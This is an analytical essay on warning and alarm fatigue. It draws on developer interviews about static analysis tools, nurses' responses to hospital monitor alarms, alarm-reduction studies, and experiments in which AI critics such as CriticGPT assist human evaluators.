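Logs and videos can show that someone left a warning unanswered, but rarely why. Researchers have therefore asked developers and nurses for their reasons, and official investigators have questioned hospital staff after patients died.

### Interviews with developers

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers recruited them with a flyer that industry contacts forwarded to colleagues. Most of the developers also ran a tool during the interview and explained what they were thinking. Those who couldn't show their own code ran FindBugs on an open-source program.

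One researcher sorted the developers' remarks by topic and the others checked the sorting. The table shows how many developers said something good or bad about each topic.

| Topic | Developers with praise | Developers with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the way they work | 7 | 15 |
| The tool's output | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

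All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile, but 19 complained that warnings didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. One of them was warned about how he reported errors in Python and couldn't find out what he should have done instead.

The interviews are weaker evidence about false positives because Johnson and colleagues don't say how many developers mentioned false positives. The 14 who complained about the tools' output may have meant false positives, the number of warnings or their layout. One developer remembered scrolling through a long list of FindBugs warnings that seemed like "a bunch of junk to sift through" because nothing put them in context. Some participants said that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tool presented its results better.

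Poor explanations can also make a tool seem less accurate than it is, as Coverity found. The Shape of Code's blog post *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) points out that developers may not want to work through a warning about complicated code. Some then accept the warning on trust and underestimate the share of warnings that are false, while others dismiss it and overestimate that share. Complaints about false positives may therefore be partly due to how warnings are worded.

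Many participants also wanted a better way to dismiss a warning. Tools often let them turn off a whole category of warnings, but one developer was afraid he would forget to turn it back on. Another wanted to note that a warning was harmless for now but could become a problem under certain conditions. Without such a note, the tool repeats a warning the developer has already considered, much as electronic health records repeat reminders a doctor has already rejected.

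The interviews covered twenty people, most of them from one company, so they can't show how common each complaint is among developers generally. They also left out developers who had never used a static analysis tool.

### Stated tolerance for false positives

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, sent an anonymous survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 responses. The survey asked developers how large a share of false warnings they would tolerate. About 90% of respondents would accept 5% false warnings, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

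Christakis and Bird recommend that designers aim for no more than 15–20% false warnings. But by their figures, 53% of developers would reject a tool with 15% false warnings, and 76% would reject one with 20%. Google's limit of 10% would satisfy between 47% and 90% of developers.

Developers probably would not behave this way. Under the checking rule, such a strict limit makes sense only if catching a real problem is worth little more than the effort of a check. Yet when Christakis and Bird asked about the trade-off directly, 50.7% of respondents said they would accept more false positives to find more real problems, while 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real problems.

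The survey also asked when developers were most willing to deal with false positives. Of the two options, 55% chose cases where a false positive was easy to recognise, and the rest chose the analysis of critical code. These answers correspond to the two quantities in the checking rule, the effort a check takes and the value of a catch. A developer who says "15%" presumably assumed typical values for both, and might give a very different figure for a possible security hole that takes a minute to check.

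Many respondents were also answering a hypothetical question, since 30% of them didn't use static analysis at all. Only 9%, about 34 people, had used it and stopped. About eight of them stopped because their team no longer required it, about seven because they couldn't find a suitable tool, and about six because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use it. False positives weren't among these main reasons, but they ranked third among difficulties, behind unwanted checks that were on by default and bad warning messages. Missed problems ranked near the bottom. One developer wrote that many people on the team ignored their analyser because of its false positives. Such people wouldn't be counted among those who had stopped, because the tool was still running.

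Facebook's experience with Infer also suggests that surveys about acceptable error rates are a poor guide to how developers behave. Developers ignored Infer's nightly list of reports but fixed most of what it reported during code review, although the Infer team believed that the share of false reports was the same in both.

Developers also don't always ask for the tools that would help them most. Christakis and Bird examined 256 failures in Microsoft's online services that needed an engineer's immediate attention, and classed 65% as reliability errors. In the survey, developers ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted a tool to find. The ranking may reflect low expectations more than indifference, because only 30% thought an analyser could have caught the reliability errors they had encountered.

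Developers' interest in a warning also depends on what they are doing when they see it. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Context Is King*, surveyed 42 developers and interviewed 11 more. They report that 71% paid attention to different kinds of warning depending on whether they were writing code, reviewing it, or checking the automatic builds and tests that follow a change. One respondent looked mainly for style problems during review, and for bugs that could break the program when checking the automatic builds.

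The percentage is approximate, since two of the survey questions on this point drew just 11 and 23 answers. The developers also said they didn't configure their tools differently for each stage, so they were apparently filtering the warnings themselves, skipping those that didn't suit the task at hand. Someone who skips a style warning while fixing a broken build may trust it and deal with it later, so a low response rate to warnings at one stage isn't necessarily a sign of distrust.

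### Nurses' reasons for not responding

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (Schondelmeyer et al., 2019), observers shadowed nine nurses at a children's hospital in 19 two-hour sessions. The nurses explained their reasoning aloud as they responded to alarms, which reduces the reliance on memory. They knew the general topic of the study but not what the researchers expected to find.

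The observers recorded 207 responses. In 162 cases the nurse was already in the patient's room, so the decision was simple. Nurses noticed the other 45 alarms from elsewhere and went to the patient for 15 of them. According to *Thinking Aloud* (2019), an editorial on the study, the nurses judged afterwards that 5 of those 15 visits had been necessary. Only 14 of the 207 responses (7%) involved a clinical intervention, such as clearing a child's airway or adjusting the oxygen supply.

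Nurses who did not respond to an alarm usually said that it had been brief or that they had another reason not to worry. For example, they had just examined the child, a colleague was in the room, or a parent was there and would call for help. Schondelmeyer and colleagues note that nurses gave clinical reasons like these for most of their decisions not to respond, although researchers often blame false alarms.

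These nurses had noticed the alarm but knew something about the patient that made a visit seem unnecessary. That is hard to reconcile with simple habituation, in which a nurse stops noticing the alarm. A new alarm sound would hardly have changed their minds. Their reasons are closer to reasoned discounting, except that they judged each alarm by the patient's situation as well as by how often alarms were right.

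However, the study was poorly suited to detecting habituation, because observers counted an alarm only if the nurse spoke about it. In the 17 sessions for which the hospital had alarm logs, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses. The nurses may have been unable to hear some of the other 308. Twice, a nurse said she could not hear one patient's alarm from another patient's room. The nurses may have heard others and thought them too trivial to mention, or they may have stopped noticing them. The stated reasons for staying away come from 30 decisions by nine nurses, and habituation could still explain many of the alarms that nobody mentioned.

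The method may also have changed the nurses' behaviour. *Thinking Aloud* points out that busy nurses seem to rely on quick, automatic judgements, and that having to explain themselves would make them reason more deliberately. A nurse who stays at the desk out of habit may think of a good clinical reason only when an observer is waiting for one.

False alarms could also be the underlying cause when nurses give another reason for not responding. Suppose a nurse thinks a visit is worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above 1%, and that the odds of a problem fall to a quarter of what they were if the nurse has just seen the child looking well. If 2% of alarms are real, the recent check lowers the chance to 0.5% and the nurse stays away. If 60% are real, the chance falls only to 27% and the nurse goes. In the first case the nurse would truthfully cite the recent check, but the check is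 enough to rule out a visit only because so few alarms are real.

Nurses do blame false alarms when a questionnaire mentions them. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Few reported ignoring alarms. These answers are compatible with the observations in the children's hospital, since a nurse can believe that false alarms dull attention and still skip a particular alarm for a specific reason. But a question that names the cause may also encourage people to agree with it.

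Of the 22 nurses who wrote comments for *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, a study in a cardiac ICU, 12 called false alarms very frequent and distracting, and 5 described a tendency to ignore alarms. One had watched several colleagues sit at the desk listening to alarms without responding. But a dozen nurses told Kowalczyk (2011), a reporter for the *Boston Globe*, that they had never seen a nurse purposely ignore an alarm. Both accounts could be accurate, because an observer across the room can't tell whether a nurse who doesn't respond has decided the alarm is harmless or doesn't care.

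### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after his heart rate fell over about 20 minutes and his heart stopped. As it fell, his monitor repeatedly sounded a low-heart-rate alarm at the central nurses' station, and warnings scrolled across three hallway signs. Ten nurses were on duty, and none could recall hearing the alarms or seeing the messages, according to HealthLeaders' *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010).

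The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services investigated and called the nurses' failure to recall the alarms "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death" (quoted in Drew and colleagues). Nurses on the unit told state investigators that constantly hearing alarms had desensitised them.

Other things went wrong besides alarm fatigue. The monitor's louder crisis alarm, which should have sounded when the man's condition became critical, was switched off. Kowalczyk (2010), in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*, reports that hospital managers didn't know why. They thought someone might have meant to pause it during an earlier emergency, and they doubted anyone had turned it off because of the noise. They also found that staff could not always hear alarms when the unit was busy.

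The hospital's first measures addressed these other causes. Within a day of the death, it had disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. It later assigned a nurse to listen for alarms at each central station until it could install new speakers and turn up the volume. Turning up the volume makes sense if nurses can't hear the alarms, but it could make matters worse if they have stopped responding because there are too many.

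The nurses' failure to recall the alarms is ambiguous evidence of fatigue. They may never have heard them, or they may have heard them, dismissed them and forgotten. Kowalczyk mentions a 15-bed unit at another hospital that averaged 942 critical alarms a day. At that rate about 13 would sound in 20 minutes, and few people could say afterwards which patients had set them off. The nurses' statements about desensitisation are better evidence, but the nurses were speaking to officials investigating a death, and fatigue may have been a less damaging explanation than carelessness.

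Alternatively, each nurse may have left the alarm to someone else. Kathryn Pelczarski of the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that studies medical devices, told Kowalczyk that she had seen this happen on units where every nurse is responsible for every alarm. This could happen even if no nurse was tired of alarms.

### The Joint Commission's alert

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned them about such cases in April 2013. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counts 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay.

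The alert lists the main contributing factors. Staff had wrongly turned off an alarm in 36 events, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, alarms were inaudible in some areas in 25, and alarm settings were improper in 21. These counts add up to 112, which is more than the number of events, so some events had more than one factor.

The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but gives no figure for it and lists it separately from the factors in its database. In an analysis for the *Boston Globe*, ECRI found 35 deaths related to patient monitor alarms since June 2004 in Pennsylvania, which had the most thorough reporting system of any state. Staff failures played a part in 28 of the deaths, and 9 of those 28 involved alarm fatigue, about a quarter of the 35. The true share could be higher if some staff turned off alarms because they were tired of them,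 so the count depends on how investigators classify such cases.

The Joint Commission cautions in a footnote against using the total of 98 to judge the frequency of these events or trends in them, because most reports are voluntary and cover only a small proportion of events. The alert also cites a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database with 566 reports of alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. ECRI's review for the *Globe* found 216 deaths in the same period, but it covered only patient monitors, whereas the alert also covers equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps.

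In 49 of the 216 deaths that Kowalczyk reviewed, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the manufacturer concluded from the monitor's log that the monitor had worked. The staff may have been telling the truth, because the volume was often too low to hear. In another 25 cases, the manufacturer found that someone had silenced the alarm. Manufacturers have an interest in clearing their equipment. In nearly 100 cases, they could not establish what had happened.

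Some of the better-documented cases suggest that staff responded selectively to alarms. The alert describes a man with a head injury whose heart rate rose and blood oxygen fell for about an hour while alarms sounded. Staff came only when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. After a death at another Massachusetts hospital, state investigators named alarm fatigue as a factor and wrote that staff lacked "a sense of urgency to address low- and mid-level alarms". Staff seem to have discounted the less urgent alarms rather than generally failed to notice alarms, although someone habituated to the ordinary alarms would also be more likely to notice a louder and faster one.

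Investigators also see only the cases that ended badly. On the children's ward filmed in Philadelphia, nurses not unusually took nearly 20 minutes to answer an alarm, even after few useless alarms, but a 20-minute delay seems extraordinary to investigators when it comes before a death. To find out how much alarm fatigue adds to the risk of death, researchers would have to compare the shifts on which patients died with similar shifts that passed without incident.

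Some of these patients might have died even with a prompt response. Cynthia Lacker, who oversaw the Pennsylvania data at ECRI, told Kowalczyk that many were elderly and extremely ill. She said some of the deaths were probably preventable, "but we don't know for sure".

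## Hospital studies that reduced the number of alarms

After its 2013 alert, the Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal and gave accredited hospitals until 2016 to adopt policies on it. Projects to reduce the number of alarms can test the idea of alarm fatigue. If useless alarms make staff slow to respond, staff should respond faster once there are fewer useless alarms.

A project to reduce alarms can affect the number of alarms, how staff respond to them, and how much harm patients suffer, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. A hospital that switched off half its alarms at random would halve the count, but it would lose half of the real warnings, and the remaining alarms would be no more likely to be real. Most studies count alarms, which monitors log automatically. Far fewer measure how quickly staff respond.

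### Ways to reduce alarms and what they can miss

| Measure | How it reduces alarms | Real events that staff may miss or learn of late |
|---|---|---|
| Wider default limits | A reading must be further from normal to trigger an alarm | A slow decline, or a reading that settles just inside the new limit |
| A delay before the alarm sounds | A reading that recovers within, say, 15 seconds triggers no alarm | A sudden, severe drop, or a series of short dips |
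| Limits set for each patient | Staff choose limits around the patient's usual readings | A new problem, if nobody resets the limits when the patient's condition changes |
| New electrodes every day | Better contact with the skin gives a cleaner signal | Few, apart from events while the electrodes are off |
| Monitoring fewer patients | Staff disconnect patients who no longer need a monitor | Any deterioration between nurses' visits |

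Lowering an alarm limit postpones the alarm by an amount that depends on how fast the patient's reading falls, while adding a delay postpones it by a fixed amount. Suppose a hospital lowers its oxygen limit from 90% to 85%. If a patient's oxygen falls by one percentage point every four seconds, the alarm sounds 20 seconds later than before. If it falls by one point every ten minutes, the alarm sounds 50 minutes later, and if it settles at 87%, the alarm never sounds. Keeping the 90% limit and adding a 15-second delay would postpone the alarm by 15 seconds in each case, which is trivial in a slow decline but could matter in a fast one.

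Small changes to alarm limits can remove many alarms. *Alarms Research*, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, reports an analysis of past alarms which found that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats a minute would remove more than half of heart-rate alarms. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% would remove 36% of oxygen alarms. But such estimates assume that patients would have fared the same without the alarms.

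In a randomised recovery-room trial included in the review by Paine and colleagues, patients whose oxygen alarm limit was 85% had 61% fewer alarms than those with the standard 90%. But 6% of them had genuinely low blood oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% at the standard limit. With the 90% limit, staff may have answered some of the earlier alarms by giving oxygen or rousing a drowsy patient, which stopped the level from falling further. The researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but staff would have learned later of sudden, severe drops.

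Filters that combine duration with severity can remove even more alarms. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026), patients had a median of 74 alerts a day. Removing faulty signals reduced this only to 67, while ignoring brief and mild deviations reduced it to 5. Most alerts therefore came from real but brief or mild deviations, as did many in the Philadelphia intensive care unit.

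The evidence for changing electrodes is mixed. One before-and-after study in the review found 46% fewer alarms per bed after nurses began changing electrodes daily, but it reported no statistical test. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) compared two neuroscience intensive care units. In one, nurses prepared the patients' skin and applied high-quality electrodes every day. Compared with the control unit, this did not reduce technical alarms, critical arrhythmia alarms or the share of arrhythmia alarms that were false. A lower oxygen limit with a longer delay did reduce oxygen alarms in the same unit. Each group had only one unit, so other differences between the units could have affected the results. But the finding on electrodes fits the count in San Francisco, where the signal was poor in only 9% of false alarms.

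Monitoring fewer patients can make the remaining alarms more accurate as well as less frequent. Staff mostly disconnect low-risk patients, so a larger share of those still monitored have real problems.

### A randomised trial of safety huddles

*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of alarm reduction on eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Staff on all eight already held a short daily safety meeting, called a huddle. The researchers paired similar wards and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would also discuss alarms. On weekdays they gave these four wards a sheet listing up to four patients with the most high-priority alarms in the previous four hours.

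Staff agreed on a change in 62% of the discussions and almost always made it within four hours. Most often they stopped monitoring the child or monitored only when the child was asleep or unsupervised. Many of these children had needed a monitor when admitted but had since improved.

Patients whose alarms staff discussed in a huddle had 135 fewer alarms per day afterwards. Comparison patients, whose alarms staff did not discuss, also had 38 fewer per day. The researchers had picked both groups because they had just had many alarms, and patients with unusually high counts tend to return towards their usual level. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have credited the huddle with the whole drop of 135, rather than the difference of 97 between the groups. Even 97 may be too high, because a coin toss assigned wards rather than individual patients.

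Across whole wards, alarms rose slightly in both groups. The wards that discussed alarms had 2 fewer per patient per day than expected (95% confidence interval from 7 fewer to 6 more). Staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day. Bonafide and colleagues estimate that discussing so few patients would remove about 5% of a typical ward's alarms, without accounting for any new patients who arrived with high alarm rates.

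The trial therefore couldn't show whether nurses respond better on a quieter ward, and the researchers did not measure response times. When they checked for harm, they found that none of the patients discussed had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and none of the 26 calls to the emergency team was related to the changes. But staff made only 346 changes, so the true rate of harm could still be close to 1%.

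### New default settings and customised limits

Changes to default settings affect every patient at once. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, 2016) describes a project in a 20-bed intensive care unit for heart and transplant patients. The hospital changed 17 settings, including limits, delays and volume, and trained all 39 nurses to use the monitors. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. The paper reports a 24% reduction, which is the fall in the total number of alarms, unadjusted for the larger number of patient-days in the second period.

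The hospital had switched off eight types of heart-rhythm alarm, which fell from 27.4 to 0.4 per patient per day and account for 94% of the total decrease. The other alarms fell only from 60.5 to 58.8. Blood pressure alarms became somewhat less frequent, but oxygen alarms did not, even though the monitors now averaged each reading over ten seconds. Alarms for a stopped heart rose from 0.44 to 0.68, perhaps because patients were sicker or nurses had not set the monitors correctly for patients with temporary pacemakers.

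The 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the project hardly changed their views. The number who agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent fell from 24 to 18. The number who thought such alarms reduced trust and led staff to turn alarms off rose from 21 to 22, and the number who said that staff responded quickly to alarms rose from 13 to 15. Sowan counted a shift as meaningful only if at least eight nurses changed their view, which did not happen for any statement.

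Several explanations are possible. Two-thirds of the alarms remained, so nurses may have noticed little difference in the ones that mattered to them. They also had little time to change their minds, because the second survey went out soon after about two weeks of training. The study didn't measure response times or patient outcomes, so it can't show whether their behaviour changed.

Customised limits depend more on the nurse. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviews nine studies. In one, by Clemenson and Tellson, adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. But busy nurses often leave the default limits in place. In Sowan's unit, a quarter of the nurses surveyed still didn't adjust alarm settings after the training.

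Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that prompts nurses to reconsider alarm limits. They installed it in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit and compared the two months before with the two months after. When a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside, a window appeared if staff had already silenced the same alarm repeatedly, or if the reading had been beyond its limit for more than 20% of the past half hour. The nurse could then change the limit or close the window.

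Heart-rate alarms fell by 9%, breathing alarms by 12% and arterial pressure alarms by 16%, while oxygen alarms stayed the same. Medium- and high-priority alarms as a whole fell by only 2.8%, from about 155 to 151 per bed per day. The total time alarms were active did not change.

Nurses nevertheless reported that staff responded better to alarms. Before the software, 44% said they had often or sometimes seen a patient in urgent need when nobody answered the alarm, and afterwards 25% did. Four fewer alarms a day seem unlikely to have had such a large effect, particularly as 70% of the nurses rarely or never saw the software's prompt. Only 28 nurses answered both surveys, and those who answered the second tended to be more experienced. The researchers compared seven survey answers and found three improvements, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.043. None of the three would pass a common correction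 for seven comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.007.

The reduction in alarms may also have had other causes. The second period fell in winter, when patients were sicker. Sicker patients tend to move less, so they may trigger fewer false alarms, as Ruppel and colleagues note. The researchers, who included staff of the software's manufacturer, found no alarm-related deaths or other serious events in either period. They did not measure response times.

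### Machine-learning filters

Machine-learning filters use patterns in past data to estimate which alarms are worth sounding. Unlike wider alarm limits, these filters can in principle reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

*Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) simulated alarms using intensive care records. Its best model had a false-alarm rate 38.4% lower than that of simple limits and caught 84.6% of real events. These rates would not be good enough for the bedside monitor in the earlier example, which caught 99 of 100 events and gave 495 false alarms. With them, the monitor would catch about 85 events and give about 305 false alarms. Precision would rise only from 17% to 22%, and the monitor would miss 14 more events. The simulation also did not model how clinicians would respond.

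A before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the benefit of a filter. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) covers 445 patients with heart recorders implanted under the skin. The number of alerts clinicians reviewed fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509, after the hospitals switched on a filter. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts in the later period. Without it, clinicians would have had 3,516 alerts to review, 745 fewer than before, so something else accounts for over two-fifths of the decrease. These counts also don't show how many of the suppressed alerts were real.

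Developers of filters for bedside monitors have a more basic difficulty because, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) notes, no public dataset records whether each alarm led to treatment. A model trained only to recognise inaccurate alarms would still let through the accurate but useless ones, which made up 63% of alarms in the Philadelphia intensive care unit.

A simple rule for suppressing repeated alerts can hide emergencies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the effect of muting a sepsis warning for a period after it sounds, as many hospitals do to reduce alert fatigue. With muting, the model's ability to identify which patients would develop sepsis fell almost to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alerts early on, and the muting that follows can silence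 warnings closer to the onset of the illness.

*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026), a review of the wider field, finds only limited evidence from prospective use that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

### Whether staff respond better

There is little evidence on whether fewer alarms lead to better responses. A review by Paine and colleagues, covering studies up to April 2015, found eight on ways to reduce alarms. Five measured patient safety, but the review reports no response times for any of them. Sowan, Ruppel and colleagues, and the huddle trial did not measure response times.

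Patient outcomes did improve at one hospital in the review. It gave every patient on one ward an oxygen monitor with wide alarm limits and a delay before the alarm sounded, and the monitors gave only about four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. This suggests that a monitor can be useful even if its alarm rarely sounds. But the ward had added monitoring, so the result doesn't show that reducing existing alarms helps patients.

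*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test, a simulation in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while alarms sounded. Half of the participants heard 18 alarms, of which 8 were actionable. The others heard the same 8 and only 3 of the 10 non-actionable ones. The first group answered 69% of its alarms and the second answered 87%. The share handled incorrectly was 9.5% in the first group and 2.6% in the second.

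The response rate may have risen only because the experimenters removed alarms that people often ignored, even if nobody responded better to the actionable ones. Someone who answered all 8 actionable alarms and half of the others would answer, on average, 13 of 18 in the first group (72%) and 9.5 of 11 in the second (86%), close to the actual results. The lower error rate is better evidence of a benefit, but it also covers both kinds of alarm.

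In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025), Ron, Barnett and colleagues did measure response times, in two Israeli intensive care units that authorized nurses to set alarm limits. The average response time rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the other. Times this short leave almost no room for improvement, and they probably reflect staff who were already close to the patient. They are weak evidence of how quickly nurses respond to an alarm from another room, which is when the long delays in Philadelphia occurred.

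Nurses can also respond faster for reasons unrelated to the number of alarms. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, studied 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder about managing alarms and 53 who did not. Response times were 15% to 23% shorter after the reminder, but the study did not examine whether alarms became less frequent. Many hospitals have trained nurses and reduced alarms at the same time, so any faster response there could come from the training alone.

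## Experiments with AI critics and human evaluators

An evaluator reading a critique can err by rejecting a true point or accepting a false one. Suppose a critic raises 100 points, half of them true. One evaluator accepts all 50 true points and 20 of the false ones. Another accepts 30 of the true points and none of the false ones. Both judge 80 points correctly, so they are equally accurate, but the first trusts the critic too much and the second too little. Alarm fatigue would make people more like the second evaluator over time. Researchers who study AI assistance have mostly worried about people trusting it too much, and few have followed anyone long enough to see a change.

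### Critiques of summaries

In one of the first experiments, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a language model on human-written critiques and asked evaluators to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of articles and stories. Half of the evaluators worked alone, while the others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could add a critique to their list with one click and then edit it.

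The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others. For a third group, people deliberately hid a flaw in each summary and recorded what it was, so the researchers had a known flaw to look for.

| Measure | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which evaluators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
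| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with a model's help, in about the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though evaluators also found more major and critical ones. They took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15% of those.

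Saunders and colleagues worried that evaluators might be accepting false critiques, so they asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid. The share judged valid hardly changed when evaluators had the model's help. But evaluators listed more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones must have grown too. If the shares in the table cover all the critiques, that number rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The stable share also doesn't show that evaluators checked the model's critiques, because copying them from a model that was right about 70% of the time would produce the same result.

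The experiment could not have detected fatigue because it compared averages between conditions rather than each evaluator's early and late responses. Saunders and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They note that a model can help even if some of its critiques are invalid, but that too many invalid ones would waste evaluators' time.

### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI tried the idea on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained on people's ratings of critiques. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

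Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained any nitpicks, and whether it contained any invented problems. In a separate test, OpenAI used naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code that an earlier contractor had caught.

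Some of the critiques came from contractors working alone, some from CriticGPT alone, and some from contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. Those who started with CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, but less often added their own.

On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors alone covered the fewest severe problems and invented the fewest. CriticGPT alone covered many more but had a much higher rate of nitpicks and invented problems. The teams covered about as many as CriticGPT alone, with a rate of nitpicks and invented problems between the two, so contractors were evidently deleting more false comments than true ones. McAleese and colleagues plot these rates without giving numbers, and call the critic's "still quite high".

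However, other contractors did not clearly prefer the cleaner critiques. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted contractor's in 63% of comparisons, and preferred the team's critique to an unassisted contractor's in 60%. The difference was within the margin of error.

The rates of invented problems also exaggerate the gap in accuracy between people and AI critics, because they are the share of critiques with at least one invented problem. CriticGPT commented on about four passages per critique, and contractors working alone made fewer comments. If every comment had an independent 20% chance of describing an invented problem, 59% of critiques with four comments would contain at least one, compared with 36% of critiques with two, even though the comments in both would be equally precise.

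*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids this difficulty by having 45 scientists separately judge whether each criticism in AI reviews of research papers is correct, concerns something significant and offers enough evidence. Their judgments distinguish invented problems from nitpicks and describe the quality of the critic, but they don't show how evaluators respond to it.

McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that contractors sometimes made such mistakes after seeing an invented problem, but neither source gives a rate.

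OpenAI also tested CriticGPT in a setting where most answers were sound, using ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers that low only 6% of the time.

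CriticGPT therefore seems to have found serious problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Many of those reports may have been true but minor. The 24% that did lead to a substantially lower rating may include false critiques that persuaded the contractor, because nobody had planted a known flaw in these answers to check the critiques against.

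Results were less encouraging in a test with known right answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly change their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs either. Such a test could measure how often a false critique leads someone to the wrong choice, but the published average does not separate out those cases.

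OpenAI can make CriticGPT more or less thorough with a search procedure that favours longer or shorter critiques. Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would help evaluators most. To find out, they would want to collect human judgements separately at each setting and train a model on each collection, but they consider this too expensive.

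OpenAI collected its data over several months, so it could in principle have looked for fatigue. But it kept changing the critics, and the paper doesn't report how individual contractors' responses changed over time. McAleese and colleagues note a lack of long-term studies that follow contractors' productivity in working oversight systems.

### Accepting false advice

Later experiments mostly varied the form of the AI's help rather than its precision. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%.

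The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, judging 60.5% correctly, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on these sentences. When raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much and accepted its mistakes. Showing them only search results and quotations improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong.

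A critique resembles the more harmful forms of help because it gives a conclusion and argues for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. But a critique of code usually points to a specific line that the evaluator can check, so the result for factual verdicts may not fully apply to code.

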